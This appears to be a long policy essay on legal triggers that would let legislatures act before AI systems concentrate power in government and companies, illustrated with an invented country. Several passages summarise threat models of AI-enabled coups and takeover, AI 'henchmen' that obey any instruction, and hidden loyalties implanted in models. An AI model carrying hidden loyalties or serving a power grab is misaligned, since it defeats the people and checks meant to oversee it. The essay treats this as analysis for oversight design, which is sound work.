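American merger law has long let authorities act before a company's position becomes entrenched. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914 and strengthened in 1950, bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Congress used "may" and "tend" so that authorities could stop monopolies "in their incipiency", while they were still forming, because breaking up a company afterwards is slow and often fails.

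In *United States v. Von's Grocery* (1966), the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had only 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales, largely because small independent shops were disappearing. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency in such cases was that "the Government always wins". Courts have since demanded much better evidence of harm to competition. Triggers for gradual entrenchment carry a similar risk. If every step towards concentration counts, officials can stop almost any step, and judges will eventually limit that power.

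Authorities now begin with a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares, so large companies count for more:

index = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a market with five equal companies scores 5 × 20² = 2,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 percent of the market. The guidelines also list mergers that "entrench or extend a dominant position" as potentially unlawful. Nvidia's 83 percent share of the AI chip market would alone give that market an index of at least 6,889.

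If the invented provider's rivals are five companies of equal size, the index for the government's AI systems would be 2,070 in year 1, 3,000 in year 2, 4,470 in year 3, 6,480 in year 4 and 8,120 in year 5. If the provider tried to buy a rival with a 10 percent share at the end of year 2, the index would rise by 1,000, ten times the limit, and the authorities could probably stop the purchase. But the provider wins its share through tenders, so the index can almost quadruple without a merger that the authorities could block.

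A legislature could apply the same method to government contracts. Before a ministry signed or renewed a large AI contract, it would calculate how the contract would change the government-wide index. An independent body would review any contract that raised the index by more than 100 points and left it above 1,800. The contracts that took the provider from 35 to 50 percent would have needed review in year 2, when 30,000 trained staff remained. The rule would give reviewers a series of dated decisions to examine during a slow process. It would also flag many sensible contracts, because most governments have only a few AI suppliers and the index starts high.

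### Business users in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a structural element that gets much less attention than its computing threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria concern the model itself, including its size, training data and test scores. Two concern its reach, namely its number of registered end users and whether it has a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

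In principle, the Commission can impose the Act's heaviest duties on a developer partly because many businesses use its model. But the count measures how many businesses use a model, not how much they depend on it. A translation tool with 10,000 small business customers would meet the threshold even if any of them could replace it in an afternoon. The invented provider would have at most a few dozen ministries and agencies as customers, however completely they relied on it. Counting the ministries' staff as end users would make the measure worse, because the number of staff falls as the ministries' dependence grows.

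The duties that follow designation don't fit the problem of dependence either. The developer of a designated model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Hacker and colleagues' reading of "systemic risk" suggests that a government's loss of its trained staff would probably fall outside the risks the developer must reduce.

### A 60 percent share held for three years

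The invented country could apply the Digital Markets Act's three-year rule to market share, designating a company once it has supplied at least 60 percent of the government's AI systems for three years running. The provider has 65 percent in year 3, 80 percent in year 4 and 90 percent in year 5, so it would meet the trigger only at the end of year 5. If the law also used the Act's deadlines of two months for notification, 45 working days for a decision and six months for compliance, the provider's duties would begin near the end of year 6.

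Other versions of the trigger would apply sooner.

| Trigger | Met at the end of | Trained staff left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 percent share for three years | Year 5 | 2,000 |
| Provider's software decides half of all cases | Year 4 | 7,000 |
| 60 percent share, once | Year 3 | 18,000 |
| 60 percent share expected next year if growth continues | Year 2 | 30,000 |
| Concentration index above 1,800, with five equal rivals | Year 1 | 40,000 |

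A three-year waiting period helps a law avoid designating companies whose dominance is temporary. Menlo's estimates suggest that a law with a 50 percent threshold and no waiting period would have designated OpenAI in 2023, and that by 2025 the company's share would have been little more than half of that threshold. But the case for waiting depends on a dominant position being easy to deal with once it has proved durable. That is roughly true of an app store, which a regulator can order to admit rivals at any time. A government that has lost its trained staff can't get them back by order, so after three years it may be too late to act on the evidence.

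The Digital Markets Act's forecasting route offers a compromise. At the end of year 2, the provider's share has just risen from 35 to 50 percent, and its contracts for the next year are probably already public. A regulator could designate the provider provisionally and impose light duties, such as keeping the ministries' data in a form that other suppliers can use. The designation would lapse if the share then fell, and a wrong forecast would cost the provider only the small expense of using compatible file formats.

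Full designation, with duties copied from the Digital Markets Act, would require the provider to let ministries move their data, make its systems work with rivals' products, drop contract terms that penalise customers for leaving and stop favouring its own add-on products. These duties help a customer who is able to leave. In year 6, the ministries could have left only by retraining thousands of people or by trusting a new supplier's system without the staff to check it. The same duties would have been far more useful in year 3, when the ministries still had 18,000 people to help with a move.

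Adding DORA's duties on customers would help, because the ministries would have to keep a tested exit plan and perhaps a minimum number of trained staff. That minimum could be based on the disagreement count above. If comparing two systems in year 5 would take 760 people, and the same office also needs people to review the cases that software doesn't decide alone, a minimum of a few thousand is easier to defend than one of 40,000.

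### Market share and political power

A structural trigger works reasonably well for dependence on a single provider, if it applies early. It works poorly for the other forms of entrenchment, partly because market share is a weak guide to political power. Apex, the fictional company whose advisers secretly favour it, supplies one government council. It gets a president to drop a proposal, though its share of all government AI spending could be only 5 percent. A company that supplies 90 percent of the government's payroll software has a strong hold on its customer but very little influence over policy. A trigger based on a narrower market, such as AI systems that advise ministers, would catch Apex, but someone would have to choose that market before knowing where the influence would appear.

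Some forms of power do not appear in procurement figures. Alongside political, economic and military power, Stead and Hobbs list epistemic power, meaning control over facts and knowledge. If most citizens got their news through one company's assistant, the company could shape what voters believe without selling the government anything. The Digital Markets Act might cover that assistant, but its duties would mostly concern fair treatment of rival products and users' control of their data.

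Sometimes the customer gains the power. A single supplier can help a government centralise control, because one set of instructions reaches every benefits and tax office in the country. A large enough buyer can also put pressure on its supplier, as the US Department of Defense did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. In the invented country, a structural trigger would restrict the company but not the minister who directs its systems. The trigger might even help the minister, who could threaten the company with a stricter reading of its duties.

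Competition remedies can also leave the same people in control. Suppose the regulator has the invented country split its AI contracts equally among three providers. The concentration index falls from 8,120 to 3,333, and the ministries get better prices and a fallback if one company fails. But if all three systems apply the same minister's rules without human review, and nine of the twelve oversight posts are still empty, an unfairly treated claimant is no better off. The three providers might also build on the same underlying model, in which case the country would still depend largely on one model.

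The better backups and fewer outages that resilience rules call for help people who rely on benefits, but they also make it more reasonable for a ministry to depend completely on its supplier. A legislature could offset this by requiring the resilience test to cover whether ministries can work without the supplier. DORA's exit plans come close to this, although the regulation is mainly meant to keep services running.

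The state can also avoid the trigger by running the software itself. The Digital Markets Act applies to "undertakings", defined as entities engaged in an economic activity. If the invented government bought the provider's software outright in year 5 and handed it to its own IT agency, there would be no market and no supplier with a share of it. The 17 million unreviewed decisions a year would continue, and the officials in charge of the agency could change the rules behind them without negotiating with anyone.

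## Control-based triggers: who can direct the AI that runs an institution

Once the hypothetical government owns its software, measures of market share no longer apply, but a single official may be able to change the rules behind millions of decisions. A control-based trigger could still apply, because it doesn't depend on whether a company or a ministry owns the software.

### What human staff can refuse

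A minister who wants a benefits office to do something improper depends on thousands of people who can leak the instruction, stall or resign. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, explains that American officials and soldiers have reason to resist a president's abuses because they have their own duty to obey the law, their values differ from the president's, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. Developers could build an AI system that always obeys, and the threat of prison or a damaged reputation would not deter it.

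One bad official can do only limited damage, but one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. In year 5, the invented country's AI systems make 17 million unreviewed decisions, which would take about 38,000 caseworkers at the year-1 pace. Someone who can edit the systems' instructions doesn't need any of those caseworkers to agree.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar extend the argument to a whole state, whose leaders could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. They don't think this will happen by default, since scrutiny will push governments towards systems that follow the law, but they expect leaders to push for personal loyalty instead. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems across the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with minimal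 legal checks, and the courts allow it. Their main concern is a seizure of power using AI that surpasses top human experts, but weaker systems can also replace the people who would have objected.

Human staff are an unreliable safeguard, though. Australian officials had legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on the Robodebt method, but the scheme still ran until 2019. Staff can also obstruct proper policies. If voters elect a government that promised to raise benefits, caseworkers who dislike the policy should still pay them. An AI system can be an improvement if it refuses illegal orders and an independent reviewer can read a record of every instruction. Much therefore depends on who sets the instructions and who else can see them.

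### AI in US federal agencies

Public figures don't show any US federal agency letting AI make most of its decisions, but use is growing quickly. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 reporting agencies and a 69 percent increase in a year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and, starting from a lower 2024 total, a 105 percent increase. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). About half of the listed uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial (Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026)).

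The number of AI uses is a poor measure of control, since a tool that summarises meetings counts the same as one that decides claims. The government's "high-impact" label is more informative because it covers uses in which AI is "the principal basis" for an important decision or action. Agencies gave it to 445 uses, or 12 percent. They have to report how they test and monitor these systems and how people can appeal, but Brookings found some of that information missing for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in operation. Contractors were involved in building 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies reported who had built them.

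The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, which has adopted AI faster than most. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil platform, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). They had also used it to create 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them.

Agencies have lost staff for reasons that mostly have little to do with AI. They replaced 20,600 of the people who left under the government's deferred resignation programmes, but the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, says around 85 percent were not replaced (Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). Those losses may now drive automation. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable'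 due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, as saying that agencies "just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a person involved. Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal access and monitor them continuously. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. These are two officials' opinions, but if staff leave first and automation follows, as Rojas describes, legislators would find it harder to notice than a decision to replace people with software.

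AI can also strengthen central control. At one agency in the health department, two AI tools look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. Any administration can check whether agencies follow its orders, but without such tools it would need many people to read the documents, and some would interpret the orders more leniently than others.

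### How other laws define control

Company law has long identified who controls an institution without waiting for that person to do something wrong. Under the Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* (1956), a company that controls a bank becomes a "bank holding company" and comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision. A company has control if it can vote at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, even if it never votes them, or if it controls the election of most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find, after offering a hearing, that a company exercises "a controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. The law presumes that a company with less than 5 percent of the voting shares does not exercise such influence.

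"Controlling influence" was vague enough that investors struggled to predict whether they would be found to have it. In 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted rebuttable presumptions of control. Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) explains that these have tiers at 5, 10 and 15 percent of the voting shares, with tighter limits on an investor's other ties to the bank at each higher tier. At 10 percent, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) presumes control if business with the investor generates 5 percent or more of the bank's yearly revenues or expenses.

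Control can come from contracts as well as shares. For banks and savings institutions, the Code of Federal Regulations presumes control when an agreement gives a company significant influence over another's "core business or policy decisions". An AI supplier whose model decides most of an office's cases might fit that description, although the supplier would argue that the office sets the policy and the model only applies it.

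Foreign-investment rules are the clearest example of control defined as a capacity. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses for threats to national security. The *Control* section of its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations defines the term as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", through shares, contracts, informal arrangements or other means.

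| Position in a business | Control? |
| --- | --- |
| 2 percent of a partnership, with sole authority over all important matters | Yes |
| 7 percent of the shares, with a right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent of the shares, with a veto over dismissing senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent of the shares, with one of seven board seats | No |
| 20 percent of the shares, with a binding agreement to remain passive | No |

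In these examples the smaller stakes carry control and the larger ones don't, because control depends on the rights attached to a stake. More than one party can have control at once. If two partners with 49 percent each can veto the general partner's major investments and choose its representatives on company boards, all three control the partnership. According to the Treasury Department, some investments that don't give control are also subject to review, including those that give a foreign investor access to certain information or a role in certain decisions.

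### Who controls an AI-run institution

A similar test for an AI-run institution would start from the powers that determine what the AI does.

| Power over the AI | Nearest equivalent in the foreign-investment rules | What an inspector could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change its instructions | Deciding policies and procedures | Who can edit them, and how many people must approve an edit |
| Retrain or replace the model | Substantially altering operations | Whether the supplier can do this without the institution's consent |
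| Switch it off | Ending a significant contract | Whether the work continues afterwards |
| Read its logs | Handling non-public information | Whether anyone outside the chain of command can read them |
| Decide who has these powers | Appointing and dismissing senior managers | Who can add or remove an administrator |

Suppose that in year 3 of the invented case, changing the benefit rules in the software requires approval from the minister, the head of the benefits office and a legal officer. In year 4, a regulation lets the minister change them alone. None of the figures the country tracks would move, but one person could now rewrite the rules behind 14 million decisions a year. A legislature could require a review whenever a change reduces the number of people whose consent is needed to alter more than a million decisions. Inspectors could largely check this in the software's access settings,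 without judging anyone's motives.

Formal powers can give a misleading picture of who controls an AI system. The ministry may have the same contractual right to switch the system off from year to year. In year 1 the right is useful because 40,000 people can take over the work. By year 5 the remaining 2,000 could do only about 4.5 percent of it, and using the right would stop benefit payments. The foreign-investment definition of control covers informal power as well as legal rights. A test for AI would have to do the same, which means occasionally switching a system off to see what happens.

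The supplier and the minister could also both have control, if the supplier can replace the model and the minister can change its instructions. But a supplier's power to refuse some uses need not count as control. Foreign-investment rules don't count certain protections for minority shareholders as control, such as a power to block contracts with the majority owner, because these let an investor defend itself without running the company. A supplier that won't let a ministry use its model for mass surveillance is in a roughly similar position. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was partly about terms of this kind, and a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

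A control test would miss undeclared influence. Even if the council that relies on the fictional company Apex had every power in the table, its AI advisers might still secretly favour Apex. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that such loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if the developer is far ahead of those inspecting its work. A test based on changes of control would also miss unintended drift in a model's behaviour through retraining, because nobody would have gained power over the model.

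### Approval by Congress, step by step

O'Keefe proposes a trigger that takes effect before anyone gains control of such a system. It would require Congress to approve certain government uses of AI one at a time. The essay's main example is a system that combines purchased data, intelligence reports, camera footage and information people have given the government, such as mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real crimes. But a malicious government could also use it against opponents and spare allies, and defendants can rarely prove that a prosecution was selective.

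Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. A statute would then ban AI, or certain types of it, in those areas unless Congress had specifically authorised it, so the crime-finding system would be illegal by default.

Congress would approve two categories in advance. The first is systems unlikely to threaten liberty on this scale, which might include "narrow" AI, such as a program that only transcribes interviews. The second is testing and development, because an agency can't describe a system to Congress if it isn't allowed to build one. Congress would pay generously for prototypes so that suppliers would take part even though it might reject the result.

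The president would then send Congress a proposal covering the underlying models, safeguards, test results, authorized operators and permitted uses. After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill permitting that one deployment, and the ban would still apply to everything else. The law could let officials make some changes without returning to Congress, such as security fixes, and prohibit others, such as using the software for something riskier. It could also set an expiry date, begin with a small deployment and expand it later, or cancel the approval automatically if officials break a condition.

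Federal employees who knowingly broke the ban, and suppliers who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would have a Congressional AI Research Office to help it judge the proposals. The office would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, some shared non-partisan experts, and clearance to examine secret systems.

Under the ban, the president needs majorities in both houses of Congress to deploy a system, and usually 60 Senate votes to end debate. If deployments were legal by default, Congress would have to pass a law to stop one, and the president could veto it. Congress could not avoid the veto by canceling the deployment itself, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without sending a bill to the president. The ban could therefore make an AI system harder to approve than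 a cabinet secretary, who needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

O'Keefe deliberately compares AI systems to cabinet secretaries. The Senate confirms only top officials because it has no time to examine everyone. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter as much as the choice of its head. Legislators also can't write a rule in advance for every choice a developer makes, or define good character in a statute, but they can examine one system's record much as they examine a nominee's.

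### The Posse Comitatus Act and law-following AI

The proposal follows the structure of the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the army to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, is a standing permission, and the president largely decides when the conditions for using it exist. Under the proposal, Congress would instead authorize each AI deployment separately, so a president could not rely on an old authorization.

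Enforcement of the 1878 Act is a poor precedent. Federal prosecutors have hardly ever used it, and they work for the president whose orders would be at issue. Courts have also been slow. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that troops sent to Los Angeles had violated the Act, but they had arrived almost three months earlier, and an appeals court soon put the order on hold. The penalties for suppliers may be more effective. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, longer than a presidential term, so a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of prosecution under the next administration.

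O'Keefe and colleagues had earlier proposed that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the person they work for, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. The argument is strongest for government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. Anyone deploying an agent in such a setting might first have to show that it follows the law. The proposal emphasizes the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and doesn't require perfect obedience to every law.

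Law-following agents would restore part of the check that a government loses when its caseworkers leave, because they would refuse an order to deny benefits to the minister's critics. They would not prevent the slow shift of power in the hypothetical country, because every step was lawful. The later essay concedes that clever systems can exploit gaps in the law without breaking it, and proposes approval by Congress as the remedy.

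Someone also has to tell the AI agents what the law means. A February 2025 executive order made the president's and the attorney general's legal interpretations binding on executive branch employees. If an agency trained its AI to accept those interpretations, the system could follow the law as the government reads it and still do what a court would later forbid. A human employee under the same order can at least doubt an interpretation and call a lawyer. An approval law could address this problem by requiring the system to follow court rulings over an agency's own reading, and by letting outsiders test whether it does.

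### Approval in the invented country

Most of the invented country's AI systems would need no approval under O'Keefe's list of likely Protected Use Cases. The ministries use AI for benefits, tax assessments and procurement, and the essay suggests that many agencies could be exempt altogether. The list would cover a tax fraud system that recommends prosecutions, but probably not the system that decides who receives benefits.

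If parliament added benefits, tax and procurement to the list, the ministries would need approval in year 1, when AI makes only a tenth of the decisions and the largest provider has 35 percent of the systems. Of the other triggers, only a strict limit on market concentration would apply so early. The approval could allow AI to make up to a quarter of decisions without human review, and the ministries would have to return to parliament before going further. They would reach that limit in year 2, with 30,000 trained staff still in place, and would need new votes for the increases to 45, 70 and 85 percent. There would then be a record of who approved each increase and when, whereas otherwise the share could grow without anyone having decided that it should.

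The same rule would catch harmless systems. A program that checks whether a claimant's address exists, or one that only approves claims and leaves every refusal to a person, would need parliamentary approval unless it fell into the narrow preapproved class. Parliament could preapprove both, but each exemption needs careful drafting, and officials would describe the next system to fit the exemption.

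Conditions also become harder to enforce over time. Suppose the approval lapses automatically once more than half of the twelve oversight posts are vacant. That happens in year 4, when seven are empty. By then AI makes 70 percent of decisions alone and 7,000 people can do the work by hand. Without approval, most benefit payments would stop within weeks, so parliament would almost certainly restore it. A milder condition would be easier to enforce, such as a ban on automating more decisions until the government fills the posts.

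Requiring approval is also a useful check only if the legislature is willing to refuse. In the United States, the president's opponents often control at least one house of Congress. In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority, and legislators in that majority would usually vote for their own ministers' software. The invented country might do better to require a larger majority or the consent of an opposition-led committee.

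### Capacity and secrecy

Congress passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined. If each of the 445 high-impact uses that agencies reported for 2025 needed its own law, those laws would outnumber all the others Congress passes, and even a tenth of them would be a sizeable share of its output. O'Keefe responds with a short list of Protected Use Cases and the research office, and points out that early Congresses voted on the exact number of troops and their rations. But O'Keefe also admits that better staff probably won't make Congress more willing to act.

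The executive branch may also come to use AI to write much of what Congress reads. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials already doing this. If the Pentagon's AI could produce a thousand-page proposal in an afternoon, Congress would need its own AI to examine it, preferably a different model from the one that wrote it.

The most serious objection is that an approval process would make it harder for the government to act by adding to delays that are already long. Brookings notes that federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the money is available, and that AI moves so fast that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. If an agency could replace an approved model with its successor without another vote, it would be using a system whose behaviour Congress never examined. If each replacement needed a vote,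 Congress would have to vote every few months or officials would have to work with an outdated and possibly less secure model. One compromise would let an agency switch models if the new one passed the tests in the original proposal and the research office had a month to object. Because of *Chadha*, the office could not have a binding veto, but members could use its objections to decide which replacements deserved a hearing.

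Delay also harms people if AI would correct mistakes in a disability programme, because every month of waiting leaves some of them without benefits they are due. Delay does less harm in the areas on O'Keefe's list. Many people would accept a slower prosecution service, for example, in return for more confidence that the government hadn't turned it against its critics.

Secrecy makes approval harder where it matters most. According to Harper, the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, and into special access programmes, which restrict information even further. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from certifying their use of common commercial AI products, which other agencies can report in bulk. The research office's cleared staff could examine secret systems,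 and Congress already attaches classified sections to its intelligence and defence bills. But if only a few dozen people are allowed to know what a vote concerns, outside experts can't point out what those people have missed, and voters can't judge the result.

### Human review that exists on paper

A trigger that applied only to decisions AI makes alone would be simpler, but an agency could avoid it by keeping a person in charge. The federal high-impact label works in roughly this way, and agencies have used this limit to avoid the label. They ruled that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, often on the grounds that AI was not the "principal basis" for the decision. Brookings identified 32 uses that had counted as risky in 2024 and lost the label in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The Office of Personnel Management has also advised that AI that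 helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026)). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision.

Controlled studies show that a person's signature on a decision can reflect little independent judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 45 percent.

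Human reviewers can become less accurate when the AI advising them improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Those who received advice from a high-quality AI spent less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those who received weaker advice. This is worrying for governments, because human review of their AI could weaken as the software improves.

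However, people do not always defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They could look up a family's history and had spoken to the caller, so they had a basis for disagreeing.

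In ordinary administration, reviewers may lack both the information and the time to check a decision properly. Poland's job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and in 2014 they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. The low rate could mean the computer was nearly always right, but people who studied the system also pointed to clerks' heavy workloads and fear of having to justify a change.

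In year 5 the invented country could claim full human review by having its 2,000 remaining caseworkers sign all 20 million decisions. Each would sign 10,000 a year and, working 1,600 hours, would have a little under ten minutes per decision. In year 1, caseworkers spent about three and a half hours on each one. Ten minutes may be enough for a simple claim, but hardly for a disputed tax assessment. The mammography results suggest that new staff replacing retired caseworkers would miss more errors, because they would never have done the work unaided.

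A legislature could test reviewers' performance instead of counting their signatures. Auditors could slip 500 decisions they know are wrong into the reviewers' normal workload and see how many they catch. If reviewers caught fewer than half, the law would treat the system as making decisions alone, and the trigger would apply. The audit would cost little, but somebody other than the ministry would have to run it, and the files would have to look genuine.

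### Private institutions

AI can also come to run hospitals, insurers and banks, and a refusal from an insurer can hurt a patient as badly as one from a benefits office. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated process to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

O'Keefe's scheme does not transfer easily to companies. Congress already creates, funds and oversees federal agencies, so requiring them to get its permission first is a fairly small step. Requiring a private company to win a vote before it automates its claims department would amount to licensing ordinary business. For a newspaper or broadcaster, the requirement would run into the First Amendment. Customers and staff can leave a company if they have alternatives, and courts can award damages against a company more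 easily than against the state. The article on law-following agents also leaves open when its requirements would be justified outside government.

A lighter approach could follow the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, under which anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank must generally give regulators 60 days' notice, and the regulators can object. Legislators could apply the same procedure to private institutions that the public can't easily avoid, such as large insurers and payment networks. Each institution would tell its existing regulator who can change its AI's instructions, replace the model, switch it off and read the logs, and would give notice before any of those powers moved to a smaller group. An insurer could still automate every claim, but it would have to give notice before its chief executive became the only person able to change the AI's instructions.

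AI developers may most need a rule on who can direct their AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a scenario in which a leading company's AI replaces its senior engineers and follows any legal instruction, including unethical ones. They recommend that developers make their systems refuse to insert hidden loyalties into later models, and design security that can withstand even their own senior executives. A company can adopt such rules itself, but its executives can usually repeal them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois would require the company to report the change only if it altered the company's published safety framework.

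## Who decides that a trigger is met, and what follows

In year 4 of the invented case, a new regulation lets the minister change the benefit rules by changing only the software. A law could require a review of that change, but somebody would have to declare that the law's condition was met, and in many countries that would be a member of the minister's own government. Every alternative to an event-based definition adds to someone's power by letting them decide when power has become too concentrated.

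### Automatic and discretionary triggers

Legislators can make a trigger automatic whenever a published figure passes a threshold, or they can leave the decision to an official. Officials with that discretion often do nothing. The State Department never decided whether Egypt's army had carried out a coup in 2013, and by January 2026 the British Treasury had not designated any critical suppliers to banks. An automatic trigger prevents this inaction, but a ministry can manipulate the figures, and a formula can't distinguish a well-run digital state from a captured one.

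A law could use a formula to start an audit that no minister can block, and leave people to decide on anything harsher. It could also have a consequence take effect after 30 days unless an official publishes signed reasons for stopping it.

### The risk from heads of government

Who should decide whether a trigger is met depends partly on who is most likely to seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Doubt about either assumption is a reason to use a lower figure.

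More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company's leader add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. The ranges are wide, and the author describes the numbers as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

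The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust all numbers of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a precise model to work from, and that their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to ignore the difference between 23 percent and 10 percent. The ranking of the routes is somewhat more reliable, because a company has to get past its own government, which can watch it and has the means to stop it, while a head of government already controls those means.

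This argument suggests that no single minister should have the power to declare a company too powerful. But the company estimate is low because governments can intervene, so it would be too low under a law that stopped them from intervening. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is more worried about companies. The leading developers are now within a few months of one another, but Cotra thinks the leader could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

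### Executive, regulator, court or legislature

The executive has the staff and the secret information needed to decide whether a trigger is met, and it can act within days. But in the invented country the executive is also the customer, and the ministers who would declare the dependence excessive are the ones who signed the contracts.

An independent regulator is less exposed to the minister's influence, but perhaps still too exposed. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued, although Congress had protected them from dismissal without cause. One of the agencies was the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. Congress can't avoid this problem by giving executive powers to an official it controls. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller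 General, whom Congress can remove, determine federal spending cuts. Congress's auditors can still investigate and publish, so they could run the early stages of a response, but an executive agency or a court would have to handle the later ones.

Courts are good at testing evidence, and judges don't usually gain anything by finding that a company is too powerful. But judges wait for someone to sue, and a slow, lawful shift in power may not injure anyone enough to give them standing to sue. The statute would have to name people who can, such as the national auditor.

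A legislature has the best claim to decide how much of the state a country should automate. But its majority often supports the government, and friendly governments can also protect each other in international bodies, as Hungary and Poland did with their promised vetoes under Article 7. Germany partly addresses the problem of majorities by letting a quarter of the members of its parliament, the Bundestag, force it to set up a committee of inquiry. The same rule would let an opposition start a review of the invented country's contracts, but not impose limits on them.

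### MetLife

The United States has tried a structural trigger applied by a committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or its size, concentration or links to other firms, could threaten US financial stability. Doing so requires votes from two thirds of the ten voting members, including the chair.

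The council designated MetLife, the largest US life insurer, in December 2014, 17 months after telling the company that it had reached the final stage of review. The only member to vote against the designation was the one the law requires to have insurance expertise. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation, without finding that MetLife was safe. She ruled that the council had assumed the company would be in financial distress instead of assessing how vulnerable it was to distress, as the council's own guidance called for. The council had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

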